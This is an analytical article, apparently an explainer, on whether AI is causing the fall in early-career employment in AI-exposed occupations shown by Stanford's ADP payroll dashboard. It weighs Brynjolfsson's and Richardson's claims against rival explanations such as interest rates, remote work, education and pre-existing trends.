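If women had the same mix of jobs as men, the gap would shrink by only about a third. The rest comes from slower growth within each exposure group, for reasons the researchers have not identified. Women and men often do different work even at the same level of exposure. In the least exposed quintile, for example, men are concentrated in manual labour and women in cleaning and health care.

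The article also described women as twice as likely as men to work in high-exposure jobs. In the dashboard's figures, women are about 1.35 times as likely as men to be in the most exposed quintile.

Even that difference between women and men is probably larger in the ADP sample than in the country. In the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used three sources to compare the share of young workers in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI. In the ADP data for 2022, 65.8% of young women and 50.8% of young men worked in these occupations, a gap of 15 percentage points. In the Current Population Survey, the shares were 37.8% and 31.4%, a gap of about 6 points.

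## How did Brynjolfsson and Richardson interpret the figures in June 2026?

In June, Brynjolfsson mainly argued that the decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations had lasted. Richardson mainly argued that AI's effect depends on a worker's career stage and on whether people use AI to replace work or to help with it. The launch data supported Brynjolfsson's point but only part of Richardson's. Both also made broader claims about causes and the future that the dashboard could not test.

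### What Brynjolfsson told *Fortune*

In an interview that Lichtenberg published on 27 June, Brynjolfsson said of the decline, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." He left the cause open but answered critics who had expected the pattern to be temporary.

This was accurate for the period up to April 2026, when early-career employment in the most exposed occupations was about 12% below its November 2022 level and still falling. The June and July readings, which came out after the interview, were also negative. But persistence is evidence only against short-lived causes. If companies were steadily moving junior office work abroad, for example, that could also cause a lasting decline.

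Brynjolfsson also said "you still get this effect" after removing the whole technology industry or all technology-related occupations. That evidence came from the study behind the dashboard, not from the monthly charts. It shows that the decline extends beyond technology companies, but it does not show that AI caused the decline elsewhere.

In his boldest claim, he compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which mechanised physical work, and predicted that the change would be "bigger and 10 times faster". Historians often date Britain's Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840. A change 10 times faster would take eight years and, counted from the release of ChatGPT, would end in late 2030.

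The dashboard can't confirm a forecast like that, and the lab's other data gave it limited support. In May 2026, seven of the 12 series in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Takeoff Tracker showed no evidence of explosive growth, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two with strong evidence was the share of income going to owners of capital, which had been rising since long before ChatGPT.

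Brynjolfsson's expectations are high for an economist but lower than those of many in the technology industry. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* contrasted him with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In the article, Brynjolfsson said only that the productivity gains would not take decades to appear this time.

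### Which claims were the reporter's?

Some of the strongest statements in the *Fortune* article are not Brynjolfsson's. The phrase "AI is eating entry-level work" comes from the description that *Fortune* attached to Lichtenberg's article for search engines and social media, which says this is what Brynjolfsson and Richardson "found last summer". Richardson was not an author of the 2025 study, and its authors had made the weaker claim that their results were consistent with an effect of AI.

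Lichtenberg also wrote, without quoting anyone, that the technology was "eliminating the on-ramp" to careers and that the mechanism "isn't mysterious". In his account, AI first takes over tasks that employers tend to give to beginners, such as summarising and scheduling. This is plausible, but the payroll data don't record who does which tasks.

The article states that Brynjolfsson had tested the finding against "every major counter-argument" and that the pattern held every time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab was less conclusive in its launch note. It cited research attributing a decline in junior hiring to remote work, and described AI's effects on the labour market as "a subject of active debate". An analysis from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that after Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added controls, the entry-level decline was not notable until 2024.

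Two of the article's descriptions of the data also need correcting:

- It describes the dashboard's payroll data as covering roughly one in six American workers. That is ADP's whole clientele of more than 26 million. The dashboard's 4.6 million workers are about 18% of that number, or roughly 3% of American workers.
- It describes the period since ChatGPT's release as nearly four years. April 2026 was 41 months after November 2022, or slightly less than three and a half years.

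### A 13% drop or a 13% gap?

Brynjolfsson was sometimes imprecise himself. In McKinsey's undated podcast *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, he said that young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations "had about a 13 percent drop in employment" when the team first did the study, and that the drop had since grown to 16 or 17 percent.

The 13% was a relative decline, but a listener could easily mistake these figures for shares of jobs lost. If 17% of jobs had been lost, 83 of every 100 workers would remain, but the dashboard's April data show about 88 remaining in the most exposed quintile.

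Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that a Stanford student who was close to graduating without a job had asked him, "Is my generation doomed?" He answered that "a lot of jobs" were being destroyed but that AI was also creating opportunities. The dashboard doesn't count jobs destroyed or opportunities created, and the August revision attributed the gap mainly to reduced hiring.

In the podcast, Brynjolfsson was partly concerned about what happens to companies that stop hiring beginners. Many firms used to be shaped like a pyramid, with a wide base of junior staff. He described them as becoming more like a diamond, with a narrower base, which saves money at first but leaves it unclear where future middle managers will come from. He called this a design problem, meaning that employers can still choose to use AI to expand what their staff do.

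### The call-centre puzzle

Brynjolfsson's earlier findings on call centres seem to differ from the dashboard's. He discussed them in *The AI Jobs Disruption* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, released two weeks before the dashboard. He told McKinsey that less skilled workers gained the most from a language model and began to perform almost as well as the most skilled. Some people at companies using the technology told him that they therefore no longer needed to hire as many of their most skilled workers.

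If that were all that was happening, employers should want more beginners and fewer veterans. But the dashboard shows employment falling among young customer service representatives and growing among older ones.

The two findings can both be true because the call-centre research measured how well people worked with AI, while the dashboard counts how many people employers keep on the payroll. If AI lets new representatives handle more calls, a company may need fewer of them, and the easiest way to reduce their number is not to hire. Later systems may also answer simple questions on their own, leaving the difficult calls to experienced staff. The dashboard can't distinguish between these possibilities.

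### The disagreement with Acemoglu

Brynjolfsson has a long-running disagreement with Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a 2024 Nobel laureate, about how much AI will raise productivity. Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.55% over the next decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Acemoglu's estimate averages less than 0.06% a year.

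Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg that he and Acemoglu had been corresponding that morning to look for common ground. They already agree that companies should use AI to complement workers instead of replacing them, but they disagree about productivity. "I don't get how he has such low productivity numbers," Brynjolfsson said. Acemoglu has called much of the discussion of AI and productivity "brainless", by which he meant speculative, not stupid.

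Brynjolfsson's optimism rests partly on recent US data. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He noted that the government had revised job growth down by about 403,000 while the economy grew at a rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, so fewer workers than previously thought were producing a lot of output. The Decoder cautioned that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure could have caused the growth. It added that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

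It would be a mistake to compare 2.7% directly with Acemoglu's 0.55%. Brynjolfsson's argument concerns output per worker, which can rise simply because workers have more equipment. In a standard approximation:

Growth in output per worker ≈ growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker

If capital's share is 40% and capital per worker grows by 3%, output per worker grows by 1.2% even with no gain in total factor productivity. A boom in data centres could raise output per worker in this way.

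In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no break from recent growth rates on Acemoglu's measure and classified it as neutral. An acceleration might still come later, so this doesn't prove Acemoglu right. Other economists have moved towards Brynjolfsson's view of the national statistics. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the newest figures showed signs of gains from AI and that Jason Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson.

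The dashboard can't settle the dispute, because the same fall in employment can accompany a large or small productivity gain. For example, a company might use an AI system instead of hiring a junior clerk who would cost $60,000 a year. The company would save $5,000 if the system cost $55,000 a year, and $50,000 if it cost $10,000. The dashboard would show one fewer young worker in either case.

Economists who agree that AI will raise productivity can still disagree about its effect on jobs. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Brynjolfsson's co-author Chandar describes a *Wall Street Journal* panel on which every economist expected AI to raise productivity. Of the 15 whose answers on employment he reports, five predicted a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain. The five included Acemoglu and Chandar himself, although Chandar added that he did not expect a "jobs bloodbath".

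### The bet with Gordon

Brynjolfsson also has a ten-year bet with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, that productivity will rise substantially by the end of the decade. He told Lichtenberg that he was "already ahead" and had always expected most of the growth to come late in the period.

He expects this because of the productivity J-curve, an idea he helped to develop. When a major technology arrives, companies spend time and money on training and reorganisation that the statistics don't count as output, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall. It rises later, when those investments pay off, so its path looks like the letter J. *The Productivity J-Curve* uses a model of this process to explain why productivity growth often slows when a technology with many uses first appears.

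Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that Brynjolfsson saw the United States moving into the curve's "harvest phase". The theory is hard to test because weak productivity growth can fit the early part of the curve and strong growth the later part, so researchers need separate evidence of the hidden investments. Winning the bet would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

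### Richardson's reading

On 16 June, six days after the launch, Richardson wrote that "AI's impact on jobs remains modest" overall, but that "dramatic differences emerge" by career stage. By April 2026, employment growth in the most and least exposed occupations differed by about 3 percentage points for all workers and about 19 points for those aged 22 to 25.

The data don't fully support the word "impact". A small gap between more and less exposed occupations doesn't show that AI had a small effect, because AI could have changed employment in both groups. For example, if AI raised employment by 2% in both groups, the gap would be the same as if it had done nothing.

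Richardson also wrote that the dashboard had shown AI's effects on software development and customer service, and its "lack of impact" on home health care. Both are causal claims. Growing employment among home health aides is compatible with AI having no effect, but the charts can't rule out an effect.

In a Bloomberg television interview on 10 June, Richardson used software developers as her main example. She said that early-career employment had fallen by 20% since ChatGPT appeared, while employment had not fallen among older developers. The 20% figure matches the team's earlier results. Her statement about older developers was too broad, at least by October, when the lab reported modest declines in the age groups just above 25.

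She was more cautious about the cause in that interview, saying that AI "looks like it's automating certain tasks" for people early in their careers. She called automation the old way of using technology and argued that employers should aim to extend what people can do. Her example was radiology, where AI can help detect patterns in scans and leave doctors more time for work with other people. The dashboard has no separate chart for radiologists.

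### Does employment grow where AI helps people?

Richardson's most hopeful claim was that "we see employment growth" in occupations and career stages where AI amplifies human abilities. She also wrote that occupations "primed for AI augmentation" had shown more lasting growth than those where people use AI to automate work.

The launch note doesn't support this for young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab linked weaker employment growth to automation use, but found "no clear monotonic relationship" with complementary use, meaning growth did not consistently rise or fall as complementary use increased.

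The shares of automation and complementary use don't add up to 100%, because some conversations with Claude fit neither category. So if automation use goes with falling employment, complementary use doesn't have to go with rising employment. The table shows four invented occupations of equal size.

| Occupation | Automation use | Complementary use | Neither | Change in early-career employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
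| A | 20% | 50% | 30% | +4% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 50% | +4% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0% | −8% |
| D | 50% | 30% | 20% | −8% |

Employment grew by 4% in the two occupations with little automation use and fell by 8% in the two with a lot. But the average change was −2% both in the occupations with high complementary use (A and C) and in those with low complementary use (B and D), so complementary use makes no difference in this example. Someone who looked only at A and D would conclude that it protects jobs.

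Richardson's reference to career stages is harder to judge. Employment of older workers grew, but the launch note reported the comparison by type of AI use only for workers aged 22 to 25. The August revision found that complementary use was associated with faster employment growth among workers in their forties. That gives her claim some support for experienced workers, but this evidence was not in the June release.

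### More guarded wording in August

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen were more careful when they released the revised study on 12 August. In the abstract of the November 2025 version, they had described their results as evidence "consistent with generative AI disproportionately impacting entry-level workers". In the August summary, they called the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI". They did not change the title, which refers to the "Employment Effects" of AI.

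They also reordered their six facts. The August summary begins with the absence of widespread job displacement, whereas the first version opened with the decline among young workers. Brynjolfsson made the same point to the *Washington Post*. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* quotes him as seeing "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", while still expecting effects on entry-level jobs. The lab had already described the overall differences as modest in June, although the "now" in that headline suggests a change of mind.

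In August, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still described complementary use much as Richardson had. They wrote that employment was "flat or rising" where people use AI more to complement workers, particularly among experienced workers. This is compatible with their regression results, as long as readers don't take it to mean that complementary use raised young workers' employment.

The clearest change was in Brynjolfsson and Richardson's answer to whether AI was causing the decline: "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." They still thought AI might be playing a meaningful role, but they warned that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample.

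## Could something other than AI explain the gap?

Other causes could explain part of the gap, and perhaps most of it. In the ADP data, interest rates and remote work account for little of the gap, and it remains when technology companies are excluded. But adjusting for education cuts it in half, and employment in exposed occupations had been declining relative to less exposed ones since mid-2020, long before ChatGPT came out.

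### How the tests work

In an occupation-level regression, early-career employment in the most exposed quintile was 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed by June 2026. To test several rival explanations for this gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat the regression with extra information about each occupation, such as the share of its workers with a college degree.

Most of these adjustments sort occupations into five groups by the characteristic being adjusted for, so the regression compares more and less exposed occupations within the same group. If the gap arose only because employers stopped wanting young graduates, for example, more and less exposed occupations with similar shares of graduates should have done about equally well, and the adjusted gap should be close to zero.

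The table shows the gap in percentage points after each adjustment, with standard errors in brackets. The authors prefer to use the firms with records back to 2018, because those records also show what happened before the pandemic.

| Adjustment | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
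| Remote work: share of job ads offering it | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Remote work: whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and college share together | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

If a factor is measured poorly, it may still be causing the gap even when the gap remains after adjusting for it. This matters most for interest rates.

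### Interest rates

In March 2022 the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate increases in four decades. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate increases are the most plausible reason for the fall in entry-level employment. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI.

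Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million US job ads, using the same exposure scores as the 2025 study. Ads for the most exposed quintile of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. About 38% of workers in that quintile were in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Ads for exposed occupations also fell more than other ads in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

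They also doubt that companies could have replaced workers so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with data protection for companies, only came out that August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI in the next six months.

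To test whether interest rates explain the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates by the economist Gregor Zens and co-authors of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to monetary policy. Occupations with high AI exposure were less sensitive on average, with a correlation of about −0.33. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to interest rates but have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap almost unchanged, at 17.8 points.

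That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. They also don't distinguish between young and older workers. A measure that puts construction near the top may miss a software company that stops hiring because investors have become more cautious. The test shows that the gap doesn't follow the historical pattern of interest-rate effects, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

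### What did the February 2026 update concede?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues published a note responding to the argument about timing. They checked when the decline began in their within-firm regression, which removes changes that affect all of a company's jobs equally. Young workers in exposed occupations started falling behind in the plain headcounts around late 2022, but the decline became significant in the regression only in 2024. They concluded that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

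This concedes much of what Iscenko and Curto Millet had said about 2023. The early fall in the number of young developers, one of the most striking features of the charts, is not good evidence of an AI effect.

The headline 19% shortfall and the dashboard's employment index both start from November 2022, so they include early losses that the authors no longer attribute mainly to AI. If the rates of decline that Lichtenberg reported in June are annual, employment in the most exposed quintile was down about 4% by April 2024 and 12% by April 2026. Roughly a third of the fall would then have happened before April 2024, in that early period.

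A later start makes AI a more plausible cause of the rest. By 2024 companies had better models, products designed for business use and more time to reorganise. The note also reported that the within-firm gap was still growing.

### Why are the within-firm estimates fragile?

Six months later, the regression behind that note proved sensitive to how the authors prepared the data. For the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and began filling in missing codes. The headcounts kept much the same pattern, but the regression results changed a lot.

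The table gives the decline among workers aged 22 to 25 relative to the least exposed quintile, in log points. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The strict rules are the minimum numbers of young workers per firm that the authors required in 2025.

| Data and rules for choosing firms | Fourth quintile | Fifth quintile |
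|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, strict rules | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −11.7 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 revision, same strict rules | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| August 2026 revision, loosest rules | −11.3 (p = 0.003) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |

Under the same rules, the estimate for the most exposed quintile fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The new data cover eleven more months in which the gap in headcounts was widening, so the estimate should have grown. The result for the fourth quintile held up.

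Small numbers probably make the regression more vulnerable than the headcounts. Suppose a firm had 3 young warehouse workers and 12 young accountants in November 2022, and has 3 and 10 in June 2026. The number of accountants has fallen by 17% relative to the number of warehouse workers. If filling in a missing code then reveals a fourth warehouse worker in November 2022, the number of warehouse workers has fallen by 25%, and the number of accountants has risen by 11% relative to it. Such changes partly cancel out across many firms. But the least exposed quintile, the comparison group, held only 6.4% of workers in the dashboard's sample, which means many firms have very few people in it.

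The lower estimate undermines the 2025 argument that shocks to whole firms explained little of the gap. The dashboard's launch figures put the gap between the fifth and first quintiles at about 20 log points, about three times the 6.8 in the revised regression. Much of the gap may therefore come from differences between firms. Young people in exposed jobs may have tended to work for firms that grew slowly or cut back.

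The two numbers come from different sets of firms, so the comparison is rough. The regression could also remove part of AI's effect. If a company uses AI to get by with fewer people in every kind of job, the regression treats the whole reduction as a firm-wide shock.

### Did technology companies hire too many people?

Technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic and cut back from 2022. Many of their employees are young and work in exposed occupations, so the cutback could look like an effect of AI.

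The technology industry accounts for only a small part of the gap. The gap is almost the same without computer occupations. In the sample of firms with records since 2021, leaving out everyone who works at technology firms, including accountants and recruiters, reduces it from 19.3 to 16.6 points.

A change in US tax law could have had a similar effect. From 2022 until Congress restored immediate deduction in 2025, Section 174 of the tax code required companies to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. A start-up that spent all its revenue on developers could owe tax even though it had made no profit. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, mention this explanation only as a hypothesis. The rule should mainly affect technology companies and developers, so the results that exclude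 them are also evidence against it.

Neither exclusion removes companies elsewhere that also overhired. For example, a bank that recruited too many analysts in 2021 stays in the data, and its later correction adds to the gap.

### A general hiring slump

The general fall in hiring could also be responsible. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), by William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, argues that the "low-hire, low-fire" labour market protects people who have jobs but hurts those looking for their first. The share of recent graduates in work has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023.

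A slump can make employers seem to be singling out young workers even if they treat all ages alike. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire nobody and lay off nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

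The same arithmetic weakens one of the main arguments that AI explains the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. But a single lasting cut in hiring can keep reducing the number of young workers for years. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, recruits 250 people aged 22 each year, and then permanently cuts that to 200.

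| Years after the cut | New recruits that year | Workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 950 |
| 2 | 200 | 900 |
| 3 | 200 | 850 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 |
| 5 | 200 | 800 |

A one-time drop in hiring would lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds gradually over four years, as workers hired before the drop turn 26 and leave the age group. If hiring fell in spring 2022, when job ads peaked, the decline would last until about spring 2026. It should be shorter in practice, because many people start after 22 or leave before 26. A decline that continued far into 2027 would be hard to explain this way.

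A general slump does not by itself explain why exposed occupations did worse. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that hiring slowed most in those occupations, for both junior and senior positions. In their data, junior and senior job ads have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, with junior ads stabilising sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior ads should have fallen more than senior ads.

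In the payroll data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers below the level needed to replace those who leave or age out of the group, and did not do this to other groups. Similar gaps among workers without degrees and among 18- to 21-year-olds also make ageing an incomplete explanation. Job ads are an imperfect guide to hiring because an employer can fill a junior position with an experienced person, and AI has made it easier to advertise jobs that a company has little intention of filling.

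### How much does the St. Louis Fed attribute to AI?

In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens estimate how much five factors contributed to changes between April 2023 and December 2025, and they don't claim that the slump explains everything. The table shows their results for recent college graduates, in percentage points, with the two smallest factors combined.

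| Factor | Share of graduates in work | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings overall | −2.64 | +2.20 |
| More openings that require AI skills | −0.79 | +1.68 |
| Contraction in manufacturing | +2.22 | −1.60 |
| Foreign-born population and women's federal employment | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Total predicted change | −1.06 | +2.18 |
| Actual change | −3.23 | +1.98 |

Rodgers and Kassens find that fewer job openings did the most harm, followed by demand for AI skills. Although they blame the business cycle, they estimate that this demand accounts for about 45% of the fall in employment and a third of the rise in unemployment among all 18- to 24-year-olds.

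These estimates are shaky, however. The five factors together predict only a third of the fall in graduate employment. The results also imply that the contraction in manufacturing helped graduates find work, which is hard to believe and suggests that the method picks up unrelated trends. The AI factor counts job ads that ask for AI skills, so it can capture employers raising their requirements, but it misses employers that have a chatbot do the work and don't advertise a job.

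### Does remote work make beginners less attractive?

Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, which is harder from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work has therefore made companies reluctant to hire beginners, and that researchers have mistaken this for an effect of AI. Occupations that are more exposed to AI also tend to be better suited to remote work. When they ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often job ads offered remote work, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

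They describe the employer's decision with a model in which a junior worker is partly an investment. In simplified notation, a junior's value to the firm is:

V(junior) = (p + λ × V(senior)) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

Here p is what the junior produces in a year minus pay and the cost of supervision, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, δ is the rate at which they leave, and r is the discount rate, which reduces the value of future gains.

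Suppose a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, p is $5,000, λ is 0.25, δ is 0.20 and r is 0.05. A junior is then worth (5,000 + 25,000) ÷ 0.50 = $60,000. If remote work makes supervision harder and learning slower, so that p falls to $2,000 and λ to 0.15, the junior's value drops to (2,000 + 15,000) ÷ 0.40 = $42,500. When juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the model divides hiring in proportion to their value, so the juniors' share of new hires would fall from 37.5% to about 30% with no AI involved.

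Lambert and Schindler tested whether remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job ads in four countries. Remote work and AI exposure each predicted a fall in the junior share of hires when analyzed separately. In a regression that included both, the remote-work effect remained and most of the AI effect disappeared.

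Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same regression on ADP's records and got the opposite result. The table shows the percentage-point change in the junior share of new hires for each standard deviation of exposure. The résumé results cover 2023 to 2025, and the ADP results compare 2025 with 2019.

| | Résumé data, separately | Résumé data, together | ADP data, separately | ADP data, together |
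|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 | −0.32 | +0.59 |
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.06 | −1.52 |

### Why do the two teams disagree?

The two teams define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler use a seniority label that the data company Revelio Labs derives from job titles and work histories, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. A 40-year-old in a first job as a programmer is junior only by the first definition, and a 25-year-old team leader only by the second. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the samples, on the grounds that the specifications are identical, but elsewhere in the study they acknowledge that the definition of "junior" might also matter.

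The samples differ greatly. Résumé data depend on people keeping their profiles up to date, and office workers are more likely to have one. ADP's data record actual employment, but only at its US clients. It's impossible to tell how much each difference matters without a sample that includes both age and seniority.

The ADP result doesn't clearly favor the AI explanation either. With both factors in the regression, the AI estimate was already −0.64 in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that year. Over 40% of the 2025 estimate was therefore present before AI could plausibly have caused it.

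Lambert and Schindler used job ads to measure which firms offered remote work, rather than which jobs would allow it, and their critics have no comparable test. Firms whose ads offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires by about 1 percentage point more than other firms with a similar mix of occupations. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent measure of AI adoption, and they caution that their findings don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

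*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The increase came from occupations that people can do from home. The paper estimates that remote work explains 64% of the increase, or about 0.4 percentage points.

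They also studied a large company that hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, the company went back to hiring beginners, except on teams whose members worked in different places. This is good evidence that distance affects hiring, though it comes from one firm. Harrington said in Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) that the conclusion applied to 2022–24 and that AI could change the situation in the next few years.

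Remote work is a less convincing explanation for the dashboard's widening gap. Remote work jumped in 2020, and Emanuel and her co-authors found that young graduates' relative unemployment rose at about that time and then stayed high. But the payroll gap kept growing until mid-2026. Lambert and Schindler suggest that the effect was delayed because emergency remote-work arrangements only became permanent over 2022 and 2023. Slow turnover in the young age group could add to the delay, as it does after a hiring slump.

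Remote work and AI may also be connected explanations for the gap. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in the newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate tasks that machines could read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If one led to the other, a regression that compares their effects will give misleading results.

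### Is education a rival cause or part of how AI works?

Of the single adjustments in the table, only education changes the result much. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with a similar share of college graduates, the gap falls from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

The adjustment would be right if something unrelated to AI had hurt young graduates. The pandemic, for example, disrupted their schooling, and employers may find recent graduates less well prepared. This could also explain why the gap grew. People aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were 19 to 23 when the pandemic began, so many were in college or had finished, while those aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 15 to 19, and many were still at school.

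But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, it would hurt graduates as a group, and the adjustment would remove much of that harm from the estimate by comparing graduates only with other graduates.

Two invented cases show why the data fit both readings equally well. In one, poor schooling reduces employment in graduate occupations by 9 points and AI reduces it by another 9. In the other, AI causes the whole 18-point reduction, half of it by replacing knowledge that all graduate occupations share. In both cases, the regression gives a reduction of 18 points without the adjustment and 9 with it.

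The authors therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, from about 9 to 18 points. The range is a sensible guide to how much education matters, but it doesn't set limits on the effect of AI, which could be below 9 points if other causes, such as differences between firms, also contribute to the gap.

With all the adjustments, statistical uncertainty widens the plausible range further, from a decline of 19 points to an increase of 3, so the data are compatible with both no gap and the full gap. The estimate is imprecise because exposure and education overlap so much. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so there are no graduate occupations with very low exposure to compare with accountants or developers.

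Separating graduate from non-graduate occupations gives mixed results. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, and AI exposure makes little difference. That fits a general problem for graduates better than one specific to AI. Among occupations where no more than 30% have degrees, young people's employment has grown in the least exposed and fallen in the most exposed, such as bank tellers and office clerks. A general problem for graduates can't explain that pattern, which also extends to workers up to age 30.

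### Was the decline already under way before ChatGPT?

When ChatGPT came out, early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations was already falling relative to less exposed ones, which economists call a pre-trend. Employment in the most exposed quintile had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home while many manual workers lost their jobs. That relative level then fell by about 30 points by June 2026.

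The first 13 points of that fall, by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have stopped at that level, which is a good reason to doubt that the whole decline is a delayed correction.

On these rounded figures, though, the relative decline was no faster after ChatGPT appeared than before it. The drop was 13 points over the roughly 29 months from mid-2020 to November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and another 17 points over the next 43 months, or about 0.40 points a month. A new cause may have replaced an earlier one and produced a decline of about the same speed, or something that began earlier may have continued.

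Frank and colleagues find a similar pattern in unemployment insurance records. Three of the five authors are affiliated with the Stanford lab that runs the dashboard. They estimated the risk of claiming unemployment benefits in 22 broad occupational groups. The risk is usually much lower in groups with high AI exposure, but that advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, the risk in the most exposed groups levelled off instead of rising faster.

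They also checked whether the change followed interest rates. When they ignored rates, AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, that effect was no longer significant. This test relies on timing, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used older estimates of which jobs are sensitive to rates. Its weakness is that rates were rising in the same months that people began to use ChatGPT, so some of AI's effect could be mistaken for an effect of rates.

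Unemployment insurance claims are also a poor guide to the early-career workers in the dashboard's main finding. The decline in their employment comes from less hiring, while claims cover people of all ages who have lost a job and often exclude new graduates, who can't claim benefits.

A second analysis by Frank and colleagues deals with this by following 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of new jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all new jobs. If a class filled 10% of all new jobs but only 9% of the exposed ones, its gap would be −10%. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. These classes also fell behind in well-paid jobs generally, so the problem wasn't specific to AI-exposed work.

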